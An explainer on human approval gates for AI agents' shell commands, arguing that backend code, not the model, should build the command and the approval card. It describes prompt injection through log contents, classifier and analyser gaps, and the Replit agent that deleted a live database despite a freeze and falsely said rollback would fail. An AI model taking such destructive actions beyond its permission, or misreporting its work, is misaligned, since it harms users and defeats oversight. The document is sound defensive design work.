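# Human approval of operating-system commands requested by AI agents, with the command built by backend code

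## What an approval gate does, and who writes the command

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions on a computer. One common tool runs operating-system commands, the same ones a person types into a terminal to list files, install a package or delete a directory. Programmers use agents of this kind, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write and test software. Some commands do irreversible damage, so developers often put them behind an approval gate, a point in the execution path where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it.

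What the approver can judge about a pending command depends on who wrote it and who wrote its description. For example, a server is running out of disk space, so a user asks an agent to delete the billing service's logs (files that record its activity) that are older than 30 days.

### From the request to the running process

The user's sentence goes first to the backend, the ordinary program code between the model and the operating system. The model cannot modify this code. The backend passes the sentence to the model with a list of available tools. The model produces text and cannot access the disk. Its text can include a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it.

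The backend uses the tool call to assemble the payload, which is everything that determines what will run: the program and its arguments, the working directory, the environment (named settings that a program inherits when it starts), the account it runs under, and the contents of any files it uses. The backend then asks the operating system to start the program. The operating system checks whether the account may delete the files, and if so, the program deletes them. The operating system has no information about whether the user wanted this. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent permissions, gives the example of a program that publishes students' marks, where the core of the operating system cannot distinguish a right grade from a wrong one. When the program finishes, the backend returns its output to the model, which may propose another command.

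The gate belongs after the payload is complete and before the program starts. If it comes earlier, the person approves a goal whose details are still undecided. The slides also give an example of this, in which an agent receives the goal of fixing grades and notifying everyone, along with credentials for the live system, and chooses the targets, values and recipients as it works. A person who approves that goal has approved almost no specific action. In the log task, the goal is "free some disk space", but the person needs to approve the deletion of specific files in a specific directory.

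### Shell strings and argument vectors

The tool call often carries a shell string. A shell is a program that reads a line of text, works out what it means and starts other programs accordingly. For the log task the line might be:

```
find /var/log/billing -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

Before `find` starts, the shell splits this line at spaces, replaces variables with their values, and expands wildcards into file names. The quotation marks around `*.log` prevent that expansion; without them, the shell might substitute the names of log files in the current directory. A single string can also run several programs, because certain characters end one command and begin another. Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code lists seven such separators, including the semicolon, the pipe and the newline. It also warns that a wildcard can expand into an option such as `-delete`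 if a file with that name exists, and it calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile".

An argument vector avoids this layer. It is a program name and its arguments passed as a list, so that no shell interprets them as text:

```
find
/var/log/billing
-type
f
-name
*.log
-mtime
+30
-delete
```

Each line is one item, and a semicolon or a space inside an item is an ordinary character. The argument vector fixes where one argument ends and the next begins, and how many programs the backend starts. The program still interprets its own arguments, so the command can still do something other than what the user meant. For example, `find` counts a file's age in whole days and drops the fraction, so `+30` matches files last modified at least 31 days ago, which is not quite what the user asked for.

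### Three designs for the same task

A gate shows the reviewer an approval card, which describes the pending action. The three designs below differ in where the card and the command come from.

| Design | Card for the log task | Who controls what the card shows | Who controls what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model summary | "Delete old billing logs to free disk space" | The model | The model |
| Raw text | The shell string itself | The model, since it wrote the string | The model |
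| Backend-built | Operation, directory, age limit and finished command | The backend | The backend, within an operation and values that the model chose |

Suppose the model writes `/var/log` instead of `/var/log/billing`. The command now deletes the old logs of every service on the machine. Under the model-summary design, the card stays the same, so even an attentive reviewer would approve it. Anthropic met the same problem when it built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code. Its March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that the company hides the agent's prose and descriptions of tool calls from the reviewer because the agent could use them to justify a bad action persuasively. A person behind a model-summary gate sees only the agent's own description of the command, which is the kind of text Anthropic removes.

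Showing the raw text lets the reviewer see the actual command, but the reviewer then has to work out what the shell will do with it. Anyone who knows what to look for can now see `/var/log`. But the text does not always show what a command will do. Claude Code's documentation illustrates its manual prompt, which combines a description with the raw text, using the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. That command looks up the word "test" in a project file and runs whatever script it finds there, and the card does not show that script. Variables cause a similar problem, since a command that deletes everything under `$LOGDIR` could delete the billing logs or, if the variable is empty, the whole disk.

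In the backend-built design the model never writes a command. It sends an action request, a structured message that names an operation from a fixed list and supplies typed values:

```
operation: delete_old_logs
service: billing
older_than_days: 30
```

The backend checks that billing is a recognized service and that 30 is a whole number in the permitted range. It looks up the log directory in its own configuration, builds the argument vector, and produces the card from the finished payload. This construction is deterministic, so the same inputs and system state always give the same output. The model can still name the wrong service or specify 3 days when the user wanted 30, but it cannot choose a different program or append a second command. The card also does not depend on the model's account of what it is doing. These are the main reasons backend construction makes approval more reliable.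 However, somebody has to write `delete_old_logs` in advance, and an agent restricted to the list can do nothing that its programmers didn't foresee. This is a severe limit for a general coding assistant but may hardly matter for a maintenance agent with a dozen routine jobs.

### Mistakes and manipulation

Harm can start with an honest mistake or with a manipulated model, and a gate has to cope with both.

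Honest mistakes include misreading a request and pursuing the user's aim further than the user would have. Anthropic's post describes several from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete the shared copies on the server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. On the log task, an agent might find that deleting the old billing logs frees too little space and move on to the invoice archive next door. In a case like this, nothing in the model's text would look suspicious. The model's summary would repeat the mistake, because the same misreading produced both the summary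 and the command.

Manipulation usually comes through prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. The log task is exposed to this because billing logs may contain text that outsiders supplied, such as a customer's name or the reference line of a payment, and an agent that opens the files reads that text. A model following an attacker's instructions may also write its summary to suit the attacker, so the card can be deliberately misleading.

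Anthropic's list of causes also includes a model pursuing its own goal, and the company blocks the action whatever the cause. That seems right for a human approval gate too, because a reviewer can rarely tell from an approval card why a model proposed an action, and doesn't need to know when the payload is visible.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells an online programming environment, deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported the case, drawing on posts by the customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems, the ones in live use. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) reported that one of them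 was to always show proposed changes before implementing them. The agent ran its commands anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

Lemkin had explicitly asked for approval, but there was no gate to enforce this. The UT Austin slides attribute the failure to a freeze that existed only as words the model could ignore, with no check in code to reject the request and no person who saw the exact change before it ran. An instruction in the model's input makes a forbidden command less likely, but it can't stop a command the model has already proposed, because nothing in the execution path reads it. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model tries to do and the program around the model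 enforces the permission rules.

A gate alone may not have saved the database. According to the slides, the command was `npm run db:push`, and a single credential gave access to both the development database and the live one. An approval card with only that raw text would not have shown Lemkin which database was about to change, so it would also have needed to name the target. Replit announced remedies for other parts of the problem: automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery of earlier states, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch the live code.

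The agent's own reports were also unreliable. Its output stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. Its later text about having "panicked" is a model's answer to a question about its behaviour, which is weak evidence of what went wrong.

### Permission rules, sandboxes and classifiers

An approval gate rarely stands alone, and product documentation tends to discuss it together with three other mechanisms that do different jobs.

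Permission rules determine whether a request reaches a person. In Claude Code, a rule can deny a command, ask about it or allow it. The program checks the rules in that order, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission. The log command uses `find` with `-delete`, which a rule allowing every `find` command does not cover. Because the command also contains an asterisk, Claude Code cannot store an exact-match permission for it, so in manual mode it asks every time. Anthropic says that a rule matches the text of a command and is not a security boundary around the program, since the same program can appear in a form that the rule doesn't match.

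A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on what a running program can read, write or contact. It applies whether or not anyone approved the command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. A sandbox that confines writes to a project folder would stop the log deletion. One that permits writes to `/var/log/billing` would allow it, but would also allow the deletion of yesterday's logs, because it restricts where a program can write and doesn't check whether a file is more than 30 days old. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within the limits, such as changing a locally installed package that the user's editor may later run outside the sandbox.

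In this setting, a classifier is a model that takes the reviewer's place and judges automatically whether a proposed action should be allowed, but it makes errors of its own. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the classifier let through 17% of a small sample of 52 overeager actions collected from real sessions. If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's classifier treats that as a reason to block. However, it rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

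### What coding agents do by default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked a person before running most commands, and many descriptions of it still assume it does. That month, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions. One reason for the change was that people stop reading prompts they see too often. By November 2026, the documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Claude Code still prompts a person when an explicit "ask" rule applies, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Scripted runs start in manual mode, and because nobody may be there to answer, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the operator has set up something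 to grant it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Codex's first safeguard is its sandbox. In a version-controlled folder, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the workspace without asking. Network access is off, and Codex asks before it uses the network or edits files outside the workspace. By default, the user reviews these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a separate agent reviews them instead and the sandbox stays the same.

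Claude Code and Codex would handle the same request differently. In Claude Code's default mode, the classifier would decide whether the user's sentence was specific enough to authorise an irreversible deletion. In Codex, the log directory would normally lie outside the workspace, so the user would get a prompt. In both products the model writes the command, so an agent's developer who wants backend code to build it has to add that design. According to the UT Austin slides, the developer also has to write the approval gate itself if a program runs unattended and calls other systems directly, because such a program never triggers a coding agent's permission prompt.

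## Building the command in backend code

A developer decides which operations the agent can request and writes backend code that turns each valid request into a complete payload.

### The action-selector pattern

The action-selector pattern is a strict version of this design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of six ways to limit what a manipulated model can do. The model translates the user's sentence into one or more predefined tool calls, and the results of those calls never return to the model. The paper compares the pattern to a switch statement, which picks one branch of a program from a fixed set. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with gaps for a few values. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gives the example of an agent that can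 send the user to a web page but can't read the page itself.

One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that searches and reorganises the files on a user's computer, for example by moving every tax-related PDF into one folder. The attacker controls the names or contents of some of those files. One of the five designs compared gives the assistant full shell access. It can then do every task, but any file it opens may contain instructions that make it run arbitrary code. Another requires the user to confirm each command. Users end up approving many commands that non-experts can't read, and an attacker could probably make a harmful one look innocent. A third allows only a fixed set of actions, which removes the injection problem because the model never sees any file. But programmers then have to do most of the work in advance, and the assistant mostly loses the fuzzy search that made a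 model useful.

The other two designs are less strict. In one, the model commits to a plan before it reads anything, but even a plan limited to finding and moving files could still move private documents to a public drive. In the other, which the case study favors, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes, a no or a category, so a malicious file can affect only what happens to that file. The case study reasons about these designs but reports no measurements.

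An agent that does the log task usually keeps the fixed list but drops the rule against reading results, because it has to know how full the disk is and whether the deletion helped. It therefore loses the immunity that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim for the full pattern. Text in a log file can still influence the agent's next request, and the list only limits what that request can be, so a person still has to review it.

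Later designs also let a model choose and ordinary code carry out the choice. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan before they act, describes deterministic code that maps each task to a function call as one way to execute the plan. A human expert can check the plan first. In *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026), a model turns a privacy requirement into structured directives. Later stages compile these into settings for a network controller and for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers.

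*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the log task. Its model reads security alerts and can request six kinds of response, such as blocking an internet address or stopping a process. A central server checks the request and expands it into the right command for Linux, Windows or macOS, so the model never writes command syntax.

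### From action request to payload

The programmers start with the list. A maintenance agent might have `show_disk_usage`, `delete_old_logs` and `restart_service`. Each operation has a schema, which specifies the fields that a request must contain and the type and range of each value. For the log task it could be:

```
delete_old_logs
    service           lower-case letters and hyphens, at most 32 characters
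    older_than_days   whole number from 1 to 365
```

When a request arrives, the backend runs its checks in a fixed order. Simplified to this one operation, the code looks like this:

```python
def prepare(agent, request, now):
    operation = OPERATIONS.get(request.operation)
    if operation is None:
        reject("unknown operation")
    values = operation.schema.parse(request.values)  # rejects wrong, missing or extra fields
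    service = SERVICES.get(values.service)
    if service is None:
        reject("unknown service")
    if not POLICY.allows(agent, operation, service):
        reject("agent may not request this")
    cutoff = now - days(values.older_than_days)
    files = sorted(logs_modified_before(service.log_dir, cutoff))
    if not files:
        reject("no matching files")
    return store(operation.build_payload(files))
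```

A rejection ends the attempt, and the backend returns the reason so that the model can send a corrected request.

| Check | Example of a request that fails it |
|---|---|
| The operation is on the list | `compress_logs`, which nobody has written |
| The fields match the schema | An age of "a month", a missing service, or an extra field called `path` |
| The named service exists | `biling` |
| This agent may request this operation on this service | Deleting the payroll service's logs |
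| The search finds something to act on | An age of 365 days when the oldest log is 200 days old |

The backend should reject a request that contains an unknown field rather than ignore the field. Suppose the model asks to delete logs and adds `exclude: disputes` because the user wants to keep the ones about disputed payments. If the backend ignored that field, it would delete those logs too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that rejects any field its policy doesn't classify, since any argument might change what the call does. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry on command injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends accepting only input that strictly conforms to a specification and checking for missing or extra inputs.

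An agent may send a well-formed request that it has no right to make. As Santos-Grueiro points out, a schema checks names and types but not authority. The backend should therefore take the agent's identity from its own session records, and any approval from the gate itself. If it accepted either from the request, the agent could copy the word "approved" from a log file into a field, and the backend could treat it as permission. UT Austin's slides put the checks in the same order for the program that publishes marks. A request without student numbers fails the schema check, one for an unknown course fails the lookup, and one from an agent with no right to publish fails the policy check.

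After these checks, the backend searches the billing service's log directory. Suppose it is 09:00 on 1 October 2026, and the search finds 412 log files last modified before 09:00 on 1 September, totalling 18.6 GB. The backend writes their exact paths, sizes and modification times to a manifest, a list of everything the operation will affect.

The manifest replaces the earlier command, which ran `find` with `-delete`. The reviewer now approves 412 particular files. The earlier command would have searched again when it ran and deleted whatever matched at that moment, so the reviewer would have been approving a search rule. The backend also avoids the rounding problem by comparing each file's modification time with an exact cut-off. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend avoiding `find`, because it can execute code on the files it matches, and would give an agent a restricted search tool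 instead.

The backend then fills in a fixed template to produce the payload:

```
program:      /usr/bin/rm
arguments:    --
              /var/log/billing/api-2026-05-02.log
              /var/log/billing/api-2026-05-03.log
              (410 more paths, all in the manifest)
directory:    /
environment:  LANG=C
account:      log-cleaner
manifest:     412 files, 18.6 GB, last modified before 2026-09-01 09:00
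```

The backend used the model's two values, `billing` and `30`, to determine which directory to search and which files to select, so nothing in this payload came directly from the model. The payload gives the full path to `rm`, so the operating system doesn't have to search for a program of that name. The `log-cleaner` account can write only to log directories. The two hyphens mark the end of the options, so `rm` treats everything after them as a file name. The unofficial Application Security Cheat Sheet's *Command Injection* page demonstrates this with `ls`, which reads `-la` as an option before the hyphens and as a file name after them. Every path in this payload starts with a slash and so can't be read as an option, which makes the hyphens a second safeguard.

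MITRE recommends argument vectors over shell strings, but its first preference is a library call, a function that the backend can run without starting an external program. For the log task, the backend could call the operating system's delete function once per path. The checks and the manifest would stay the same, and the template would contain a function in place of `rm`. Library calls also avoid Linux's limit on the total length of an argument list. The 412 paths fit easily, but 100,000 may not. If the list were too long, a backend that uses an external program would have to delete in batches or pass the list in a file, and the contents of that file would then be part of the payload.

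Finally, the backend stores the payload and manifest where the agent cannot write, and returns only a reference number to the model. The gate's code, rules and records need the same protection. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) places all of them outside the agent's writable area. An early version of that system verified only the structured request, and testing showed that it would run a file that had changed after approval.

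### Why approval becomes more reliable

The case for this design rests on four claims:

1. There are few enough forms of command that a reviewer can learn them and a programmer can test them.
2. The card and the command come from the same fields, so they describe the same action.
3. Manipulated text can change only which operation the model requests and the values it supplies.
4. The same request in the same system state produces the same payload.

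If all four conditions are true, a reviewer who knows the operation and reads its values knows what will run. Each condition depends on implementation details.

Free-form shell commands have no fixed set of forms, so *CARE* (2026), a system that checks them before they run, first has to convert each one to a standard form, and it still refers unclear cases to a language model. `delete_old_logs` has one form, so a programmer can fill a test directory with files aged 29, 30 and 31 days and confirm that the right ones appear in the manifest. However, the operations on a short list can still be hard to judge. *LUMOS* (2026), an agent that operates Windows applications, has about ten actions, including typing text and pressing a key. A reviewer could learn them all quickly and still not know what an approved action would do, because typing into the right window can do almost anything. A better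 measure than the number of operations is how much the effect of each one can vary once its values are known.

The card and the command agree only if the backend writes the card from the finished payload. Suppose someone has mistakenly entered `/var/log` as the billing service's directory. A card based on the request would read "billing logs" while the command deleted old logs for every service. A card based on the payload would show the wrong directory and a manifest full of other services' files. Either way, the model can't make the card differ from the command, though a programmer still can.

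Building the command in backend code limits what manipulated text can do, as long as the values remain plain data. Koutidis and colleagues say that an attack on their design can affect the choice of response and its argument, but never the command syntax. Their server checks that the response is on the list and that each argument has the right form, then scans the finished command for forbidden programs and shell characters. Santos-Grueiro also restricts each value taken from untrusted text to the one field for which trusted code validated it. A file path from an error log might be acceptable as the target of an edit, but the same text can't also select the tool or count as an approval.

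The choices left to the model can still do harm, as a small live test by Koutidis and colleagues shows. They fed their system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model produced 41 requests. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 requests correctly blocked the attacker's address, even after an alert in which the researchers had planted an instruction. In the second attack, the model produced a request to stop a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The researchers say the argument check would reject this request because the target had the wrong form. In the third, the expected response was to disable a valid account that an intruder was using. The model instead produced four requests to block an address, which the list allowed.

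The paper counts both errors as contained. That is fair for the malformed target, although the same check would have passed a wrong process number in the right format. The four address blocks are harder to call contained, because the checks would have let them run, leaving the compromised account active. Nothing ran in this test because every request was waiting for manual approval. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones, so its error rate is weak evidence of theirs, but the checks would treat the same request the same way whichever model sent it. Jing's structured requests also let through 4 of 18 attacks in that variant of a 313-case benchmark.

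Keeping payloads identical takes some care in the code. The current time affects which files are old enough, so the backend has to record it with the request. An operating system may also list a directory's files in a different order each time, so the pseudocode sorts them. With both fixed, a programmer can rebuild a payload from the records and compare it with what the reviewer saw. A programmer can't count on doing this with a command written by a language model. Jing asked three models to judge the same cases five times each at temperature 0, the setting that should minimise randomness, and the repeated answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Those models were deciding whether to allow actions, so the figures don't measure how much the commands they write would vary, but they make it risky to assume that a model will write the same command twice.

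The backend builds the command deterministically only after the model has made its request. The same sentence from a user could lead the model to request 30 days one time and 3 days the next, and the backend would build each payload exactly as requested.

### Wrong requests, faulty templates and open-ended work

The backend can still build a valid command from a wrong request. If the user meant the invoicing service but the model wrote `billing`, and that service exists and the agent has permission to act on it, the backend will build a valid command for the wrong service. Building the command in the backend makes it clear what will happen but can't establish that the user wanted it, which I think is the reason to keep a human reviewer. The design does make the reviewer's job easier, because the mistake is now in one of two short fields.

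The schema can also rule out some mistakes. If the company never wants to delete logs from the last two weeks, raising the minimum age from 1 day to 14 stops a request for 3 days before it reaches the reviewer. MITRE calls this checking against business rules and gives the example of the word "boat", which is a valid string of letters but invalid where the program expects a colour. Such rules work only for requests that are always wrong, so they can't catch a request for `billing` when the user meant invoices.

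Templates can also contain bugs. Suppose a programmer reverses the date comparison in `delete_old_logs`. The operation would delete the recent logs and keep the old ones every time it ran. A reviewer might notice the dates on the card, but it would be unwise to rely on that after fifty correct deletions. This can make a template worse than a model, whose mistakes vary between requests. But a repeatable bug is also much easier to find, and one correction fixes it for every later request. The test directory with files of known ages would expose the reversed comparison immediately. Reviewing the design is a poor substitute for such tests. Jing found four defects in the implementation, all by running test cases.

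The strongest practical objection is that nobody can list in advance the commands that programming work will require. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, defines them partly by their use of one command's output to guide the next. An agent fixing a failed test may need to search the code, read an error, install a missing package and run one test with unusual settings, and it learns which of these steps it needs only as it works. A list that covered them all would in effect give the agent a shell.

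Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no design that solves this for their coding assistant. Asking the user to confirm sensitive steps would be burdensome, and a manipulated agent might put the harmful step in the code it writes, which the user would run later. Their safest design lets the agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted description of its functions, so the agent can't read the explanations and examples that came with the code.

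A developer can instead let the agent write and run anything inside a sandbox, and require any operation that affects live systems to go through the closed list. In the Replit case, an operation called `apply_migration` with a required `database` field would have shown the target database on the card, and the agent could still have edited and tested code elsewhere. The sandbox has to block every other route to the live database, because an agent that can reach the database from a shell can bypass the list.

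*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a product with a similar division. Registered handlers manage sessions, model choice and server configuration, while the agent handles open-ended problems. The paper shows that both routes can exist in one tool, but because the user types the commands that go to the handlers, it doesn't test whether a model would use a closed list well.

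Security response has the same problem on a smaller scale. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, such as blocking and quarantining, over repairs such as installing a patch or restoring an earlier configuration. Repairs would need a longer list or a human approval step.

### Operations that accept a script

A developer who gets tired of adding operations may be tempted to add a general one, such as `run_script` with a `path` field. It looks like any other entry because it has a name and a typed value, and the backend can check that the file exists and build an argument vector to run it. The card would show "Run /work/cleanup.sh".

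The `run_script` operation loses almost all the benefits of building the command in backend code. The reviewer can learn its form, but the form doesn't limit its effect. The card and the command still share a field, but that field contains only the name of the file that determines what happens. If the agent can write to that file, manipulated text can again determine the whole program. The same request also has a different effect whenever the file changes. MITRE distinguishes software that inserts outside values into a fixed command from software that lets outside input choose the entire command, and `run_script` turns the first kind into the second.

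Santos-Grueiro treats shell text, database queries, generated code and installation scripts as payloads with their own effects. Even when the file path or message around them is valid, they need either a validator that limits what they can do or authorisation for their exact effect. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) requires the model's output to match a strict pattern, but one part of that pattern is free shell text. The format lets the training software find and score the command, and a sandbox limits what the command can do. A reviewer would find this output no easier to judge than a raw shell string.

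Smaller additions can cause the same problem. An `extra_arguments` field in `delete_old_logs` would let the model pass options that the programmers never tested, and an `environment` field could change how the program behaves without changing its name or arguments. For each field, the developer should check whether any permitted value could change the kind of operation performed. No value of `older_than_days` can do this, because the field only determines which old logs are deleted.

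A script is acceptable if programmers wrote it, the agent can't edit it, and it takes only typed values. The list used by Koutidis and colleagues includes a custom-script response roughly like this, in which the central server supplies the template. Such a script is a template in another language, so it needs the same tests as `delete_old_logs`, and the payload should include its contents as well as its name.

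## Showing the reviewer what will run

The backend has stored a payload that deletes 412 files, and a person must decide whether to let it run. That person reads an approval card rather than the payload itself, so the approval means little unless the card matches the payload.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised this problem long before agents did. A digital signature is computed from a document's bits with the signer's secret key, but the signer sees only how software displays those bits on a screen. If the screen shows a contract for £100 and the signed bits encode one for £10,000, the signature is mathematically valid even though the signer never agreed to that contract. In the 1990s, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign", often shortened to WYSIWYS, for the property that rules this out.

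A strong signature algorithm can't by itself guarantee that "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that security also depends on the integrity of the computer that runs the signing software. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the WYSIWYS statement "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. An approval card is also only a representation. It will show "412 files" at the top, and few reviewers will read all 412 paths.

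The rule can still be useful for approval cards if stated as two requirements. Trusted code must produce the card from the stored payload, and payloads that differ in a way that matters must produce different cards. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that a confirmation form in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, fails the second requirement. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The form forwards whatever message the tool's server writes, and the protocol's specification already directs sensitive interactions to a different mode. A developer can test for this failure by generating many different payloads and checking that no two produce the same card.

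Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the rule to coding agents and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

1. Trusted code renders the card from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
2. The card includes the facts that matter for security, such as irreversible destruction or contact with an outside server.
3. The card and the answer travel through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer.
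4. Only the approved action can run under that approval.

Weng gives two reasons why this is harder for agents than for signatures. First, the agent, which is untrusted, normally writes the description that the user reads. Second, trusted code that monitors an agent from outside detects only low-level events, such as a program starting with certain arguments, and has to infer what they mean. A backend that builds the command itself avoids most of the second difficulty, because the operation and the files it affects are already known.

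### The card for the log deletion

For the payload in the log task, the backend could produce this card:

```
DELETE 412 FILES (18.6 GB) FROM /var/log/billing

User's request  "Delete the billing service's logs that are
                older than 30 days."
Server          billing-01 (production)
Operation       delete_old_logs, service "billing", 30 days
Files           412, all in /var/log/billing   [show all paths]
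Last modified   2026-05-02 23:59 to 2026-08-31 23:59
Runs as         log-cleaner
Command         /usr/bin/rm -- (412 paths)     [show full payload]
Can be undone   NO. rm deletes permanently, and no backup of
                these files is on record.

Agent's explanation (written by the agent, not verified)
                "Removing old billing logs to free disk space."

                [Refuse]          [Approve]
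```

The backend received the user's request before the model did, so it can quote the original words. The other lines above the agent's explanation come from the payload, the manifest and the backend's records.

| Line | Where the backend gets it | A mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Its own configuration | A change to the live system instead of a test copy |
| Files | The manifest | `/var/log` in place of `/var/log/billing` |
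| Last modified | The manifest | 3 days in place of 30, or a reversed date comparison |
| Runs as | The payload | An account with more access than the job needs |
| Can be undone | The operation's definition and the backup records | Deletion of the only copy |

The heading deserves the most care because some reviewers will read little else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In answers to the questions about permission requests, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully and 33.6% reported skimming them. Some focus on one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% looking at the command or title. The heading therefore contains the verb, the number of files and the directory. The backend must work out the directory from the manifest. If the 412 files were in two directories,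 the heading would have to name both.

Reversibility is harder to determine than the other facts because the argument vector for `rm` doesn't show whether a backup exists. The programmer who writes `delete_old_logs` can record that it deletes permanently, and the backend can then check whether a backup covers every file in the manifest. If the backup covers only 300 of the 412 files, the card should show both numbers. The backend shouldn't rely on the agent for this information, since the Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. In their survey, 69.2% of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable.

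Kodathala and colleagues built a card of this kind and set rules for its text. The card shows every value in quotation marks with its type, so that the number 30 and the text "30" look different. It replaces invisible characters with visible codes and a warning. It shortens long values but lets the reviewer expand them, and a field name chosen by the agent can never appear as one of the card's own labels. The schema for `delete_old_logs` makes most of these rules unnecessary for the model's two values. File names still need them, because any program that can write to the log directory can choose the names, and some may contain text from a customer.

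The agent's explanation is at the bottom, with its own label. It may include useful information, such as the need for 15 GB of free disk space before tonight's invoice run. But a reviewer may still trust a false explanation despite the label. Kodathala and colleagues keep the explanation collapsed until the reviewer opens it. Quoting the user's request near the top gives the reviewer something more reliable to compare with the files and dates.

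### Decoding a command or rendering stored fields

Trusted code can also produce a card for a command the model wrote, but it has to decode the command first. Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that does this. It removes padding, undoes encodings, fills in variables and reads any local script the command runs. It also tracks where files came from so that it can recognise a program the agent downloaded earlier. It then looks for dangerous effects, including reading passwords, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project folder. Commands that it can positively identify as harmless run without a prompt. The prototype marks anything it can't classify as "uninspectable" and sends it to a person.

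Weng tested the prototype on GTFOBins, a community catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype passed 10.0% of the 1,330 documented abuses without a warning and flagged the rest. It identified a specific danger in only 405 of the flagged cases and marked the other 792 uninspectable. For most flagged commands, the reviewer would therefore learn that the action might be dangerous, but not what it did.

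Of the 133 silent passes, 85 were writes to temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and 8 were basic steps such as creating a directory. Another 19 wrote files that would become dangerous only if a later step used them. The remaining 21 were real gaps in the analysis.

The prototype had the opposite problem with normal commands. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples from tldr-pages, a community guide to everyday command use, as uninspectable, and passed only 4.1% without a prompt. This probably overstates how often a working developer would see a prompt, because the examples cover 6,503 tools and rare commands count as much as common ones.

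Both results depend on the prototype's trust list, the tools it passes without asking. Every abuse it missed used a tool on the list, and most uninspectable commands used a tool that wasn't on it. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through, and a shorter one would do the reverse. Weng concludes that this trade-off is unavoidable for an analyser that looks only at the command. It can become less severe, though, since an improvement to the analysis reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%.

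A backend that renders its own fields avoids this choice for the operations on its list. To produce the log card from the original `find` command, a decoder would need to know how `find` handles each option, run the same search without deleting anything, and count the results. The backend has already run the search and stored the manifest. Weng's analyser can at least try to analyse commands outside the list, so a developer who also gives the agent an unrestricted shell would still need a decoder or a sandbox.

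*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) falls between these two cases. Its design, for agents that operate a web browser, builds the card from the pending web action and refuses the action unless someone approves it. The design was implemented in a working browser and tested on 24 scenarios, with a program in place of the human confirmer. The details of a web form are probably easier to extract than the effects of a shell command, because the form already has named fields and a destination.

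Weng's prototype implements the analysis, the card's text and the check that the approved command is the one that runs. It only assumes that the trusted code intercepts every consequential action, so the agent has no other route to the disk or network, and that the agent can't draw over the card or answer it. Weng tested the prototype against a program that imitates a compromised agent, not commercial agents.

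Backend-built commands also depend on both assumptions, so a shell must not give the agent another way to delete the logs. If the card appears in the terminal where the agent prints its output, the agent may be able to print a fake one. Weng considers a terminal on a shared machine the weakest place for the card. A separate page that the backend serves and the agent cannot access is better.

### Tests with simulated approvers and language models

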